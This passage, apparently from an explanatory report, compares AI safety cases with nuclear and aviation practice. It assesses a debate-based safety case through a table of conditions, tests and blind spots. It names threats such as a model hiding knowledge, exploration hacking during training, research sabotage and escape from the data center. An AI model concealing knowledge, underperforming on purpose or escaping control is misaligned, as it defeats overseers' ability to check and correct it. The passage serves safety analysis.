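Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that AI researchers have adopted the term without enough of the practice. In those industries, a safety case begins with a systematic search for hazards and covers a system from early design to retirement. Many AI safety cases instead justify a single decision to deploy a finished model. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aerospace, where engineering decisions made throughout development, rather than crash-free test flights, make systems safe to deploy.

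They criticize AI safety cases in general, and the debate sketch avoids part of this criticism because its argument runs from the choice of training method through deployment. However, the sketch takes the pretrained model as given. An aviation engineer would also expect it to cover every hazard in the same detail, but it does so only for research sabotage, leaving aside escape from the data center and malicious code.

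### What developers can test before deployment

Developers can test most of the conditions to some extent, but each test leaves something out.

| Condition | Possible test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| People judge subclaims without systematic errors | Hold trial debates on questions with known answers | Biases on questions nobody can check |
| Bob knows what Alice knows | Compare their answers to the same subclaims | Knowledge that Alice conceals |
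| Alice can answer her subclaims and has stable arguments | Change some answers slightly and see whether conclusions change | Harder questions than those tested |
| Training has reached equilibrium without exploration hacking | Keep Alice fixed, train Bob further and see whether her reward falls | Strategies that Bob also avoids |
| The error rate stays low in deployment | Have a red team train a model to misbehave, and see whether debate training corrects it | Situations that arise only in deployment |
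| A few errors cannot cause serious harm | Try to break out of the data center or slip a false paper past the checks | Attacks the testers did not think of |

Buhl and colleagues list the test for exploration hacking as one of several ideas, and they expect a reliable method to also require looking inside the model. Developers can also only partly test the condition on human judges. They can measure judges' accuracy in mathematics, where they know the answers, but the safety case depends on judges' accuracy on research questions whose answers nobody knows.

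Continued training during deployment can correct later errors if debate detects them, but retraining would come too late if a single action could cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues say that their argument does not cover such high-stakes systems, and that these will probably include the most dangerous superhuman systems.
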